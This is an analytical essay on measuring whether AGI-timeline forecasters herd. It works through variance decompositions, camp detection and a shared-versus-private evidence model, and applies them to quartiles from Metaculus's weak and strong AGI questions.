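If there are two camps, people may copy members of their own camp and ignore the other. Suppose three forecasters expect waits of 5, 10 and 20 years, and another three expect 40, 80 and 160. If each camp then herds completely, everyone in the first says 10 and everyone in the second says 80.

On the log scale, total variance splits into variance within camps and variance between them, just as the variance of a pooled distribution splits into stated uncertainty and disagreement. The table uses natural logarithms.

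| | Waits (years) | Variance within camps | Variance between camps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5, 10, 20 and 40, 80, 160 | 0.32 | 1.08 | 1.40 |
| After | 10, 10, 10 and 80, 80, 80 | 0 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

Disagreement inside each camp has disappeared, but total variance has fallen by only 23%, and the standard deviation by 12%. The interquartile range doesn't change if the 25th and 75th percentiles are defined as the middle values of the lower and upper halves, since these are 10 and 80 both before and after. With software that interpolates between neighbouring values, as some does, the ratio of the two percentiles rises from 5.7 to 8.

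Total disagreement can even increase. If the camps settle on 8 and 100 years instead of 10 and 80, total variance is 14% higher than at the start, even though everyone has copied the rest of their camp. An analyst who saw only the total variance would probably rule out herding.

People who switch camps cause the opposite problem. Suppose 76 of 100 forecasters expect a wait of 10 years and 24 expect 80. More than three quarters are in the early camp, so the 25th and 75th percentiles are both 10 and the interquartile range is zero. If four people move to the late camp, the 75th percentile jumps to 80 and the interquartile range to 70 years, but the variance of the log waits rises by only 11%. If the four later change back, the interquartile range returns to zero, and the group appears to have reached complete agreement.

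When the camps are closer to equal, the interquartile range can instead miss large shifts between them. If each camp starts with 50 people, 20 could switch from the late camp to the early one without changing the range. Real camps have some width, so the jumps would be less abrupt than in this example, but the interquartile range is still a poor main statistic when one camp holds about a quarter of the group.

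### Looking for camps without inventing them

*Hartigan's dip test* checks whether a set of forecasts has more than one peak. It compares the forecasts' cumulative curve, which shows the share of forecasters at or below each wait, with the closest cumulative curve of a single-peaked distribution. The dip is the largest vertical gap between the two curves, and the closest curve is the one that makes this gap smallest. If the dip is larger than random samples from a flat distribution usually produce, the forecasts probably have more than one peak.

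The test can miss real camps. If two equally large camps each follow a bell curve of the same width, their combined distribution has two peaks only when their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. In a group of a dozen, the test will probably miss all but the widest splits. In a large survey, it may also pick up peaks that don't matter, because people like to answer 10, 20, 50 or 100 years. Running the test on simulated answers from a single crowd with the same rounding is a sensible precaution. The choice of scale matters here too, because a distribution can have one peak in years and two in log waits, or the reverse.

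*Mixture models* estimate where the camps are. The analyst fits two bell curves to the log waits, each with its own centre, width and share of the group, and checks whether they describe the forecasts much better than one curve does. The model also estimates the probability that each forecaster belongs to each camp, which helps the analyst track people who change sides. But if a single camp's forecasts are lopsided, two curves will often fit them better than one, so a good fit doesn't prove that there are two schools of thought. One of the curves could also end up fitting only a few answers of 100 million years.

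When the camps are known, an analyst can track the variance within and between them separately and see herding inside each camp. Choosing the camps after seeing the dates is risky. If the log waits of a single crowd follow a bell curve, and an analyst labels everyone below the median "early" and everyone above it "late", the difference between these two invented camps accounts for 64% of the total variance.

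Invented camps can also make it look as if people are herding. Suppose the crowd's spread stays the same between two surveys, but individuals change their forecasts a little, with a correlation of 0.9 between their log waits at the two dates. If the analyst divides people by their dates in the second survey and then looks back at the same people in the first, variance within the camps appears to have fallen by 25%, even though nobody has copied anybody. This happens because the analyst used the second survey to define the camps. If the analyst divides people by their first dates instead, variance within the camps appears to rise and the gap between their averages appears to shrink by 10%.

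It is safer to define camps by something other than the forecasts. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a survey of people at three AI conferences in 2018, in which the conference a person attended had a statistically significant effect on every forecast. People at HLAI, a conference on human-level AI, gave earlier dates and were less uncertain. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. An analyst can define groups like these before looking at any dates. They may account for little of the total disagreement, though, and people who studied on the same continent don't necessarily read one another's forecasts. For a herding test, the most useful groups would be based on who reads or works with whom, recorded before the first survey in the comparison.

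## How much narrowing shared evidence would produce

Before calling a fall in disagreement excessive, an analyst needs to know how far it would have fallen if forecasters had only reacted to the same news. In a simple model, that amount depends on how much surer the forecasters have become. News that makes everyone much surer about when AGI will arrive should bring their dates much closer together, but a large fall in disagreement needs another explanation if forecasters are about as unsure as before.

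### A model of shared and private evidence

The model comes from an accounting paper, *Using Analysts' Forecasts to Measure Properties of Analysts' Information Environment* (Barron, Kim and colleagues, 1998), about stock analysts who forecast a company's earnings. Each analyst combines evidence that everyone has with private evidence, then publishes an honest best estimate. The AGI test below is a new application of this model. Barron and colleagues mention herding only as a complication and call its effect on their measures "an open issue".

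For AGI, the quantity to estimate is the logarithm of the wait. The model describes the quality of evidence by its *precision*, which is 1 divided by the variance. Evidence that pins down the log wait with a standard deviation of 1 has a precision of 1, and evidence with a standard deviation of 0.5 has a precision of 4. Precision is convenient because independent pieces of evidence simply add up. If the shared evidence has precision h and each forecaster's private evidence has precision s, each forecaster has a total precision of h + s and a stated variance of

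V = 1/(h + s)

A forecaster's best estimate is an average of what the shared and the private evidence suggest, weighted by precision. The private evidence therefore gets a weight of s/(h + s), or sV. Forecasters differ only in their private evidence, which varies between them with a variance of 1/s. Multiplying that by the square of its weight gives their disagreement, expressed as a variance:

D = (sV)² × 1/s = sV² = s/(h + s)²

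These formulas assume bell curves on the log scale and private evidence of equal quality. Barron and colleagues also prove a more general result, V = C + D, where C is the uncertainty from flaws in the shared evidence. They call C/V "consensus", and it equals h/(h + s) when private evidence is of equal quality. Botosan and Harris, whom they cite, found that consensus rose immediately and stayed higher when companies started publishing quarterly figures for separate parts of their business. The model predicts such a rise when shared evidence improves.

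Barron and colleagues calculate V from the error in the average forecast, which they know once the company announces its earnings. Some herding tests also need the outcome. One uses the ratio of error to dispersion, which Gualdi and De Martino (2009) calculate in a toy model in *How does informational heterogeneity affect the quality of forecasts?* The arrival date of AGI is not yet known, but many forecasters publish a distribution over dates, and its width can stand in for V.

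### What shared evidence does to the spread

If new shared evidence arrives but no new private evidence does, h rises and s stays the same. The standard deviation of the forecasters' medians, √D = √s × V, should then fall in proportion to V.

For example, let h be 0.75 and s be 0.25. The total precision is 1, so each forecaster has a stated standard deviation of 1.0, and their medians have a standard deviation of 0.5. Then a series of model releases raises h to 1.31. The stated standard deviation falls to 0.8 and V falls to 0.8² = 0.64. Disagreement should therefore fall to 64% of its old level, or 0.32. It falls faster than the stated standard deviation because better shared evidence reduces the weight each person gives to private evidence, which is the only thing they differ on.

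If the middle forecaster first expects to wait 20 years for AGI, about two thirds of the forecasters' medians lie between 12 and 33 years. If the releases cut the middle wait to 10 years by halving everyone's wait, two thirds of the medians would lie between 6 and 16 years. For the same cut in the middle wait, the model predicts a narrower range of about 7 to 14 years.

People probably don't start from the same beliefs about AGI. If they did, V = C + D would mean that disagreement (D) couldn't exceed stated variance (V). But the FAOL answers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey had a standard deviation of about 1.1 between medians and 0.36 within a typical person's distribution, which makes D about nine times V. Either the respondents were far too confident, or they started with very different views.

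The rule also holds when forecasters start with different beliefs. Suppose an optimist expects to wait 15 years and a sceptic 60, each with precision 1, and shared evidence with precision 0.5625 points to a wait of 10 years. Each forecaster's new log wait is 64% of the old one plus 36% of the log of 10, so the optimist moves to 13 years and the sceptic to 31. The ratio between their waits falls from 4 to 2.4, which reduces the gap on the log scale to 64% of its original size. If the evidence had pointed to a wait of 100 years, both would have moved later, but the ratio would still be 2.4. Shared evidence adds the same amount to each forecaster's new log wait, so it cancels out of the difference between any two of them.

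The rule requires people to give their starting beliefs less weight as evidence accumulates. *Do macro-forecasters herd?* (Clements, 2018) describes a model by Patton and Timmermann in which economists always give the same weight to their personal view of long-run growth or inflation. Some AGI forecasters may do the same. If views that no evidence affects had a standard deviation of 0.3, out of an initial total of 0.5, and were unrelated to the other sources of disagreement, disagreement would fall only to 79% of its initial level instead of 64%.

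### Adding herding

Now suppose that each forecaster moves a fraction λ of the way towards the group's average log wait before publishing. Every distance from the average shrinks by that fraction, so herding multiplies the standard deviation of the medians by 1 − λ. If V₁ and V₂ are the stated variances at the two dates, and R is the second standard deviation of the medians divided by the first, then

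R = (V₂/V₁) × (1 − λ), so λ = 1 − R/(V₂/V₁)

In the example, V₂/V₁ is 0.64, so shared evidence would leave 64% of the original disagreement. If only 40% remains, the excess narrowing is 24 percentage points, and λ = 1 − 0.40/0.64 = 0.375.

| | Shared precision h | Private precision s | Stated standard deviation | Standard deviation of medians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
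| After, without herding | 1.31 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| After, with λ = 0.375 | 1.31 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.20 |

Shared evidence and herding both shrink the gaps between forecasters' medians by the same proportion and leave the forecasters in the same order, so the medians alone can't distinguish the two. The test also needs the widths of the forecasters' stated ranges, because only these show how much shrinkage to expect from shared evidence.

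The spread narrows by the same amount whichever date the forecasters copy. If they all move 38% of the way towards one famous person's date, it falls by as much as if they had moved 38% of the way towards the average. λ is how far each forecaster moves, not the share of forecasters who herd. If half of a large group adopted the average and the other half ignored it, the standard deviation would fall by 29%.

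The test also detects only changes in herding. If forecasters moved halfway towards the average at both dates, the spread would fall exactly as predicted and the estimate of λ would be zero. If they herded less at the second date than at the first, the estimate would be negative, which could look like anti-herding. Testing for herding after 2020 therefore requires assuming that people weren't already copying one another in 2020, or at least were copying less.

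### How herding can escape the test

The model assumes that everyone reads the news the same way. In practice, one forecaster may see a high score on an AI test as a sign that AGI is close, while another suspects that the answers were in the training data. Suppose that, in the example, a typical forecaster's reading of the new evidence implies a wait three times as long as the average reading does, or a third as long, for reasons unrelated to their earlier views. Without herding, the standard deviation of the medians would then rise from 0.50 to 0.51, even though everyone had become surer. Herding with λ = 0.375 would bring it down to 0.32, the same value the benchmark predicts for a group that doesn't herd.

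Such differences can last forever, even with unlimited evidence, as Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) showed in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*. In their basic example, two people try to learn which of two states the world is in by watching the same endless series of signals. If both know how often each signal appears in each state, they eventually agree. But if they are even slightly unsure of those frequencies, their doubt can take a form that leaves both almost certain that they will end up with significantly different beliefs. Each is nearly sure that they will learn the truth and that the other person won't.

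They illustrate the problem with a country suspected of having a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at one site is strong evidence, and residue at three sites looks conclusive. But if inspectors find residue everywhere, they should wonder whether their instruments are faulty. Two inspectors who trusted the instruments to different degrees could then draw opposite conclusions from the same readings.

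Whether people keep agreeing depends on how much probability they give to unlikely interpretations of the evidence. In Acemoglu and colleagues' main example, agreement lasts when beliefs about the signal frequencies have thin tails, as in a bell curve, but not when they have thick tails, as in a lognormal distribution. They also found that beliefs can stay very close for a long time before separating. Comparing the spread of forecasts at two points in time could therefore show either the convergence or the later split, without any change in how much people copy one another.

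In other models, shared evidence can increase disagreement. In Suen's *Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation* (2025), people disagree about how biased a public source is, and long exposure to it can drive their opinions further from each other and from the truth. Loh and Phelan (2018) show that two people who simplify a complicated question may disagree more strongly the more identical information they receive, because the information covers fewer dimensions than their picture of the world. AGI forecasting seems vulnerable to this, because a benchmark score is a single number, while a forecaster may have separate views about computing power, algorithms, money and regulation.

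Forecasters who interpret the news the same way can still move apart if some were more certain to begin with. Suppose two people both expect a wait of 40 years, one with a total precision of 1 and the other with 4. If new evidence with a precision of 1 points to 10 years, the less certain forecaster moves to 20 years and the more certain one only to 30. Because AGI dates moved so much after 2020, differences in confidence could have created a lot of new disagreement.

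New private evidence also hides herding. By the formula for D, disagreement rises with s while s is below h, and falls once s is above it. Disagreement is low with no private evidence because everyone repeats what the shared evidence suggests, and it is low with very good private evidence because everyone is close to the truth. The table keeps h at 1.

| Private precision s | Stated standard deviation | Standard deviation of medians |
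|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

A low spread can therefore mean either that forecasters know a great deal or that they have almost no private information. *Forecast Dispersion and the Price Impact of Macroeconomic News* describes both cases among analysts who predict economic statistics. In its model, low dispersion reflects precise private information among experienced analysts and reliance on noisy public signals among inexperienced ones.

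Even when private evidence brings forecasts closer together, it leaves more disagreement than the test predicts. When s rises from 1 to 4 in the table, V falls from 0.5 to 0.2, so the test predicts that the standard deviation of the medians will fall from 0.50 to 0.20, but it falls only to 0.40. In the main example, private evidence would have to become about 2.6 times as precise to completely hide a λ of 0.38.

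Increases of that size happen among stock analysts. Byard, whose work Barron and colleagues cite, found that private information made up 20% of total precision a year before a company announced its earnings, and 56% just before the announcement. If V had halved over that year, the standard deviation of the forecasts would also have halved under the shared-evidence rule, but would have risen by 18% with Byard's percentages. AGI forecasters may likewise do more private work as the predicted dates approach, especially if they work at AI companies and see unreleased models.

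Herding can also affect the stated widths, which is the most serious problem for the test. A forecaster who copies a date and then notices that many people agree with it may feel more confident, as the students in the Zurich experiment did after seeing one another's answers. In the main example, the evidence justifies a stated standard deviation of 0.8. If herding leads people to report 0.63 instead, V appears to have fallen to 40% of its old level. Disagreement has also fallen to 40%, so the test finds no herding. Ordinary overconfidence is less harmful, because if people report widths that are too narrow by the same proportion at both dates, the error cancels out of V₂/V₁.

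### How the test can find herding that isn't there

When forecasters publish their private work, it becomes shared evidence. They then have less private evidence to disagree about, so the spread falls by more than the stated widths predict. In the main example, the fall to 40% could happen without herding if publication reduced private precision by 61%. In the extreme case, ten forecasters starting with the same h and s would tell one another everything they knew. They would then agree completely, although each would still have a stated standard deviation of 0.55. The test would estimate λ as 1, meaning total herding, even though they had only shared information.

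Moving part of the way towards a better-informed colleague's date isn't herding either, but the test can't separate a justified move from an excessive one. So λ is better read as a measure of how much forecasters influenced one another, and only some of that influence may be herding.

Barron and colleagues also assume that any evidence two analysts share is available to all of them. But AGI forecasters who work together share data and arguments that outsiders haven't seen. If a team finishes a joint study between the two dates, its members may converge more than the rule predicts while the rest of the group doesn't.

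A more basic difficulty is that the evidence available now can't remove all the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. Its arrival depends partly on future events, such as wars or changes in regulation, whereas a company about to announce its earnings has already earned most of the money. This uncertainty widens everyone's distribution without making their medians differ. If it accounts for 0.4 of the initial stated variance of 1.0, only the other 0.6 can shrink in response to evidence. When the total falls to 0.64, that part falls to 0.24, or 40% of its old level. Shared evidence alone would then explain the whole fall in disagreement, and the correct λ would be zero instead of 0.38. Nobody knows how large the fixed part is, so it is sensible to calculate λ for several values of it.

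Slow updating can produce the same false result. Suppose ten forecasters all expect a wait of 40 years, and a new model gives them good reason to expect 20. If only five have updated when a survey takes place, the ten medians have a standard deviation of 0.35 on the log scale. By the next survey the other five have updated too, and the standard deviation falls to zero even though no one copied anyone else.

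Clements found that slow updating distorts the usual herding tests for economic forecasts as well. An economist who hasn't looked at the data for a while can improve a forecast by moving it towards the average, because other people's forecasts contain newer information. Differences that come from noise, meaning anything that doesn't make a forecast more accurate, also cause false positives. Economic studies frequently report herding or anti-herding, but after allowing for these problems, Clements found little evidence of either in American forecasts of inflation and growth from 1981 to 2013. AGI forecasters also differ in their models and assumptions, so I expect similar false positives when the tests are applied to their forecasts.

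Assuming bell curves can cause a large error. The assumption has some support as a description of the spread between people. *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation* reports an experiment with 32 factual questions. For 84% of them, a statistical test found no clear departure from a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on the log scale) in people's first answers. But the model also assumes that each person's own distribution has this shape, and many AGI forecasters may instead be weighing two scenarios.

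Suppose two forecasters think that AGI will take either 10 years, if current methods are enough, or 100 years if they aren't. One gives the short wait a 45% chance and the other gives it 55%, so their medians are 100 years and 10 years. Then a new AI model leads both to double their odds of the short wait. Their chances rise to 62% and 71%, and both medians are now 10 years, but the average stated variance has fallen by only about 11%. The test would indicate complete herding, even though both forecasters had made a modest and correct adjustment to the same news.

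Repeating the test with the 25th and 75th percentiles helps catch such cases. In the example, both forecasters have a 25th percentile of 10 years and a 75th percentile of 100 years, before and after the news. If the medians converge sharply but the other percentiles hardly move, the shape of the distributions probably caused the convergence.

### The data the test needs

The test needs matched forecasters who answer the same question at two dates. For each person, it requires:

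- the median date at both times;
- the width of the person's own distribution at both times, such as the 25th and 75th percentiles;
- the day on which the person made each forecast.

For a bell curve on the log scale, a forecaster's stated standard deviation is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the 75th percentile wait to the 25th, divided by 1.35. A forecaster whose 25th and 75th percentiles are 10 and 40 years therefore has a stated standard deviation of about 1.03. Its square is that forecaster's V, and the test uses the average V across forecasters.

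Log waits spread out as time passes, even if nobody revises a date, so the analysis needs to correct for this. The stated widths also grow, though not necessarily at the rate the rule assumes. Measuring both sets of forecasts from the second date avoids most of the problem, as long as none of the percentile dates in the earlier set has already passed.

The widths have to be accurate because small errors in them change λ. If the second stated standard deviation in the main example were 0.85 instead of 0.80, λ would be 0.45, and if it were 0.75, λ would be 0.29. With ten unmatched forecasters at each date, sampling error alone could produce the example's excess fall of 38%.

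Some sources publish each forecaster's median but give a full distribution only for the pooled forecast. If the pool averages everyone's probabilities, its variance on the log scale is roughly V + D, so subtracting D, the variance of the medians, gives an estimate of V. In the example, the pooled variance before the news would be 1.25, and subtracting 0.25 gives the correct value of 1.

If a source gives no widths, the analyst can run the calculation backwards. Shared evidence alone would halve the standard deviation of the medians only if the forecasters' stated standard deviations fell by 29%, and would reduce it to 40% of its original value only if they fell by 37%. The analyst can then judge from what the forecasters wrote at the time whether they had become that much surer.

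## What Metaculus forecasts show

Metaculus has collected AGI forecasts continuously since January 2020, and its users could herd because they can see the crowd's date while choosing their own. Testing for this requires each forecaster's median and range, but the site normally publishes only the quartiles of everyone's combined forecast. Those quartiles have not steadily narrowed, but this doesn't rule out herding, because they could stay the same even if most of the crowd were copying others.

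### The two questions

Metaculus has two main questions about AGI, with different tests. The weak question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), opened on 18 January 2020. Its author is a user called Anthony. An early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, used the name AGI without "weakly" and required a single AI system to:

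- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation, at the level of a chatbot award called the Loebner Silver Prize;
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences where only common sense shows what a pronoun refers to;
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
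- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be "unified", so a bundle of specialised programs wouldn't count. It should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example.

The strong question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), opened on 23 August 2020. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* has a March 2026 copy of its tests. The Turing test lasts two hours, includes images and audio, and uses judges who are trying to identify the machine. The system must also control a robot to assemble a detailed model Ferrari from written instructions, average at least 90% on exam questions from many fields, and do well on a set of programming problems. However, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that these criteria set a lower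 bar than many common definitions of AGI.

At the end of October 2025, the median forecast was 17 October 2027 for the weak question and June 2033 for the strong one. The two groups of forecasters probably had many members in common, but their medians were more than five years apart because the questions were worded differently.

### How Metaculus combines the dates

Forecasters on these questions use sliders to draw a probability curve over dates, and can combine up to five simple curves if they have several scenarios in mind. They can also put some probability on dates beyond the end of the question's range, which is around 2200 for both questions.

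Metaculus calls the combined forecast the Community Prediction. It keeps only the latest forecast from each person and ranks these from oldest to newest. The forecast in position *n* gets a weight proportional to e^√n, so recent forecasts count much more than old ones. The site's rule of thumb is that about √N of a question's *N* forecasters have to forecast or update to change the result substantially.

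The weights are more concentrated on recent forecasts than that rule suggests. In August 2025 the weak question had 1,674 forecasters. Under the formula, the newest 55 forecasts would have had half the total weight, the newest 180 about 90%, and the oldest 1,000 together less than 0.01%. The effective sample size would have been about 160 equally weighted forecasters.

Metaculus describes its combined forecast as a median weighted by recency. On a yes-or-no question, that is the median of people's probabilities. On a date question, each forecaster gives a probability curve over possible dates. The site could pool these curves by averaging them or by taking the median chance for each date. Either way, the published quartiles describe the combined curve and don't show how far apart the forecasters' own medians are.

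Metaculus hides the Community Prediction when a question first opens, so that the earliest forecasts don't bias later ones. For the weak question, this period probably lasted two days, until 20 January 2020. That is the date listed for the question's spot score, which by default is taken when the Community Prediction is revealed, according to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*. Since then, forecasters have been able to see the crowd's answer unless they chose a setting that hides it. The strong question has about 650 comments and a list of factors that might bring AGI forward or delay it. Someone who moves towards the crowd after reading those may have learned something from them.

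Individual forecasts exist, but outsiders have had trouble getting them. Metaculus staff reviewed 13,683 predictions on 88 resolved AI questions with numerical or date answers, and told a reader who wanted the dataset to use the site's public data interface. Charles Dillon found in *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality* that the interface's history of such forecasts was incomplete. But *Analysing individual contributions* plots the effect of single users on the Community Prediction, so at least one analysis has used individual records.

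### The quartiles

The table gives the quartiles from saved copies of the two question pages. Only the last copy of each question has a reliable date, so the others are ordered by number of forecasters. The final column is the wait until the 75th percentile divided by the wait until the 25th, both measured from when the copy was saved.

| Question | Forecasters | 25% by | 50% by | 75% by | Middle half (years) | Ratio of waits |
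|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (Metaculus) | 1,516 | Dec 2025 | Nov 2027 | Jun 2032 | 6.5 | 5–9 |
| Weak (Metaculus) | 1,523 | Dec 2025 | Oct 2027 | Mar 2032 | 6.3 | 5–9 |
| Weak (Metaculus) | 1,663 | Dec 2025 | May 2027 | May 2030 | 4.4 | about 12 |
| Weak (Metaculus) | 1,674 (Aug 2025) | Jan 2026 | Apr 2027 | Jun 2030 | 4.4 | about 13 |
| Strong (Metaculus) | 1,437 | Jul 2027 | Jan 2032 | Apr 2043 | 15.7 | 5–7 |
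| Strong (Metaculus) | 1,499 | Oct 2026 | Apr 2030 | Apr 2038 | 11.5 | 5–7 |
| Strong (Metaculus) | about 1,800 (Oct 2025) | Oct 2028 | Jun 2033 | Jun 2045 | 16.7 | 6.6 |

The ratios for undated copies depend on an estimate of their age. The weak question gained about 25 forecasters a month on average up to August 2025, but only about 11 a month over the following year. At those rates, it would have reached 1,516 forecasters between mid-2024 and February 2025. The same method puts the two older copies of the strong question between early 2023 and late 2024.

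The Metaculus median for AGI was about 2070 in 2020, and by May 2024 *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) was citing 2032 for the strong question. Most of that fall came before the earliest quartiles in the table, so the series lacks quartiles for the period that matters most. If forecasters converged as their dates moved nearly 40 years earlier, the table would not show it. Metaculus would be the best source for the missing quartiles, since it should still have the underlying forecasts.

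More medians than quartiles are available for 2026. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* shows a median of April 2033 for the strong question on 26 February. Longterm Wiki shows September 2032 on 15 March, a shift of seven months in less than three weeks. On 26 July, Metaculus's list of AGI questions gave October 2032 for the strong question, with about 1,900 forecasters, and 23 August 2028 for the weak one, with about 1,800. These medians show that the crowd's date had stopped shifting rapidly toward earlier years, but they don't measure its spread.

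### When years and ratios disagree

On the weak question, the middle half was 6.5 years wide in the copy with 1,516 forecasters, 3.7 years in the copy with 1,581, and 4.4 years in the copy with 1,674, an overall drop of a third. Between the first and last of these copies, the ratio of waits rose from somewhere between 5 and 9 to about 13. In late August 2025 the lower quartile was only four months away, and a wait that short makes the ratio large.

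Some of that increase happened only because time passed. Measuring both copies from late August 2025 removes this effect. The older copy's quartiles are then 0.29 and 6.8 years away, a ratio of about 23, and the newer copy's ratio is 13, so the spread narrowed. On the log scale, the distance between the quartiles fell by 19%. But 40% of that fall came from the lower quartile moving four weeks, from 12 December 2025 to 9 January 2026, which would have made almost no difference if the forecast had been for 2040.

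The strong question gives a different picture. The table below compares neighbouring copies and measures both from the date of the later one.

| Comparison | Middle half (years) | Ratio of waits |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, 1,516 to 1,674 forecasters | 6.5 → 4.4 | 23 → 13 |
| Strong, 1,437 to 1,499 forecasters | 15.7 → 11.5 | little change, between 5 and 7 |
| Strong, 1,499 to about 1,800 forecasters | 11.5 → 16.7 | 13 → 6.6 |

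Between the first two copies of the strong question, the width of the middle half in years shrank by more than a quarter, while the ratio hardly changed. This happens when every wait shrinks by roughly the same proportion.

By October 2025, the middle half of the forecast had become 45% wider in years, but the ratio of the wait until the 75% date to the wait until the 25% date had halved. The 25% date had moved from October 2026 to October 2028, which tripled a wait of about one year. The 75% date had moved from 2038 to 2045, which lengthened the wait only from 12.5 years to 19.6. An analyst could therefore report either growing disagreement or rapid convergence, depending on whether they measured the spread in years or as a ratio.

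The spread clearly narrowed on both scales in only one of the three comparisons, the one for the weak question. This is modest evidence that the question's combined forecast became more concentrated, but it doesn't show that individual forecasters' predictions moved closer together.

### Copying can leave the quartiles unchanged

Suppose ten forecasters have submitted different curves, and 90 newcomers each adjust their sliders to reproduce the displayed combined curve. The average of all 100 curves is the same as the average of the first ten, so the published quartiles don't move. But 90 of the 100 forecasters now have the same median. Disagreement between forecasters has almost disappeared, and their average stated uncertainty has risen just enough to keep the pooled variance the same.

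Copying can also narrow the combined curve. If the newcomers copy only the median and draw tight curves around it, the quartiles move closer together. But the quartiles would also move closer together if the newcomers had independently reached similar dates and were confident in them.

The October 2025 quartiles reveal little about how much the forecasters disagree with one another. If the combined forecast is roughly a bell curve on the log scale, a quartile ratio of 6.6 corresponds to a pooled standard deviation of about 1.4 on that scale. If the forecasters' medians have a standard deviation of 0.5, complete agreement on the median, with no change in anyone's stated uncertainty, would reduce the ratio only to 5.9. If the medians have a standard deviation of 1, complete agreement would reduce it to 3.8. The published quartiles are consistent with either case.

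Without the forecasters' medians, an analyst can't estimate excess narrowing either.

Dillon avoided the problem by looking at yes-or-no questions, where each person's forecast is a single probability and the interquartile range measures disagreement directly. Critics of Metaculus had suggested that its points system encouraged lazy users to copy the median. He reasoned that if latecomers were copying the median, the interquartile range should shrink as more people joined. He used the first quarter of each question's life to limit the effect of new information.

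| Forecasters so far | Average interquartile range (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 18.6 |
| 4 | 22.2 |
| 8 | 21.1 |
| 16 | 20.5 |
| 32 | 20.9 |

The range of forecasts didn't shrink appreciably after the fourth forecaster. The crowd's forecast also moved by an average of 7.4 percentage points as a question went from 16 forecasters to 32, so later forecasters weren't simply repeating the existing median. Dillon found little evidence of herding, or at least concluded that it didn't increase as more people joined.

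If three in ten people copied the median at every stage, the range could stay constant and still be narrower than it should be. His questions also resolved within a year, so users would soon learn their scores. A question about AGI may not resolve for decades, so people have less reason to copy for points, but also less reason to work out their own date.

### New arrivals and old forecasts

The group of people behind the combined forecast changes constantly, and the weighting increases the effect of those changes. On a question with 1,800 forecasters, 42 newcomers would be about 2% of the people but have 40% of the weight. Suppose they arrive after a major model release and share the existing median but are more certain, with a 75th percentile only three times as far away as the 25th. The same ratio for the combined forecast would fall from 6.6 to about 4.5, even though nobody else had changed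 their forecast.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that prediction markets often move quickly to earlier dates after major releases. On Metaculus, some of the movement may come from existing users who update and some from people the news draws to the question. The combined forecast treats both groups as the newest forecasters, so readers can't separate the two groups using the published figures.

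The spread can widen again in the same way. When the excitement fades and a few sceptics revisit the question, their forecasts move to the front of the ranking and those of the enthusiasts move back. This might explain why the range covering the middle half of forecasts on the weak question narrowed to 3.7 years and then widened to 4.4, though the quartiles alone can't confirm it.

Old forecasts have almost no weight in the published figures, but they would be a serious problem for anyone who obtained the individual forecasts and weighted all forecasters equally. By default, Metaculus withdraws a forecast after 10% of a question's lifetime unless the user updates or reaffirms it. These questions run from 2020 to about 2200, so 10% is 18 years, and a forecast from January 2020 could stand until 2038. An analyst would need a much stricter limit, such as the three-month window suggested earlier.

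A skills.sh guide to the Metaculus data interface lists a public, unweighted version of the combined forecast. Comparing it with the weighted version would show how far recent forecasters differ from everyone before them. If only the weighted version narrowed, that would suggest a change in who had forecast recently. But the unweighted version is still a pooled distribution, so copying could leave it unchanged too.

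### Disagreement about the tests

Forecasters can agree about AI and still choose different dates because they interpret the tests differently. On Manifold, another forecasting site, one trader bet against the market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* because of its *Montezuma's Revenge* and "unified system" requirements. Two people could both believe that an AI system is already capable of passing, but one might expect a lab to run the tests next year, while the other thinks no lab will bother with an old Atari game before 2030.

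The strong question has attracted the opposite complaint. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* asks whether the system that eventually satisfies the criteria will deserve to be called AGI. Its author worries that a rigid model, unable to create truly new capabilities for itself, could still pass. The market at one point gave a 76% chance that the question was too weak, but it had only seven traders.

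These doubts matter more as the date approaches. A two-year delay while a lab arranges the Atari test makes little difference to a forecast of 2070, but it can more than double the wait when the median is less than two years away, as it was on the weak question in August 2025. Better AI models don't resolve these doubts, so forecasters may continue to disagree about them even when they share the same evidence about AI progress.

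The weak question's recent history fits that explanation. Its median was 18 October 2025 when the Manifold market opened, and by July 2026 it was August 2028. The median wait rose from 1.6 years in August 2025 to 2.1 in July 2026, but on the strong question it fell from 7.6 years in October 2025 to 6.2 in July 2026. Forecasters may have grown more doubtful that anyone would run the weak question's tests, or that the judges would accept the result, while expecting more capable AI sooner. Other reasons are possible, including a change in who was forecasting.

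A ruling on the criteria could also bring forecasts together without forecasters copying each other. The original weak question left disputes to its author and two AI experts of his choice, and Metaculus administrators can clarify an open question. If they announced that a system could skip the Atari game, people who had expected the game to cause a long delay would probably move their forecasts closer to everyone else's. Analysts should therefore note the dates of clarifications and avoid comparing forecasts made before and after one.

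### What individual forecasts would add

With individual forecasts, an analyst could apply the test for excess narrowing to matched forecasters and look at newcomers separately. The full records from 2020 to 2023 would be especially useful because they cover most of the fall in the median.

Records of when people forecast would help too, because Metaculus keeps a history of the crowd's date. Researchers could then count how many people chose a median within a few weeks of the date they were shown. A commenter on Dillon's post found that, on yes-or-no questions, users chose the crowd's median unusually often, even when it wasn't a multiple of five. This suggests some people copy the displayed number, though the commenter didn't say how many.

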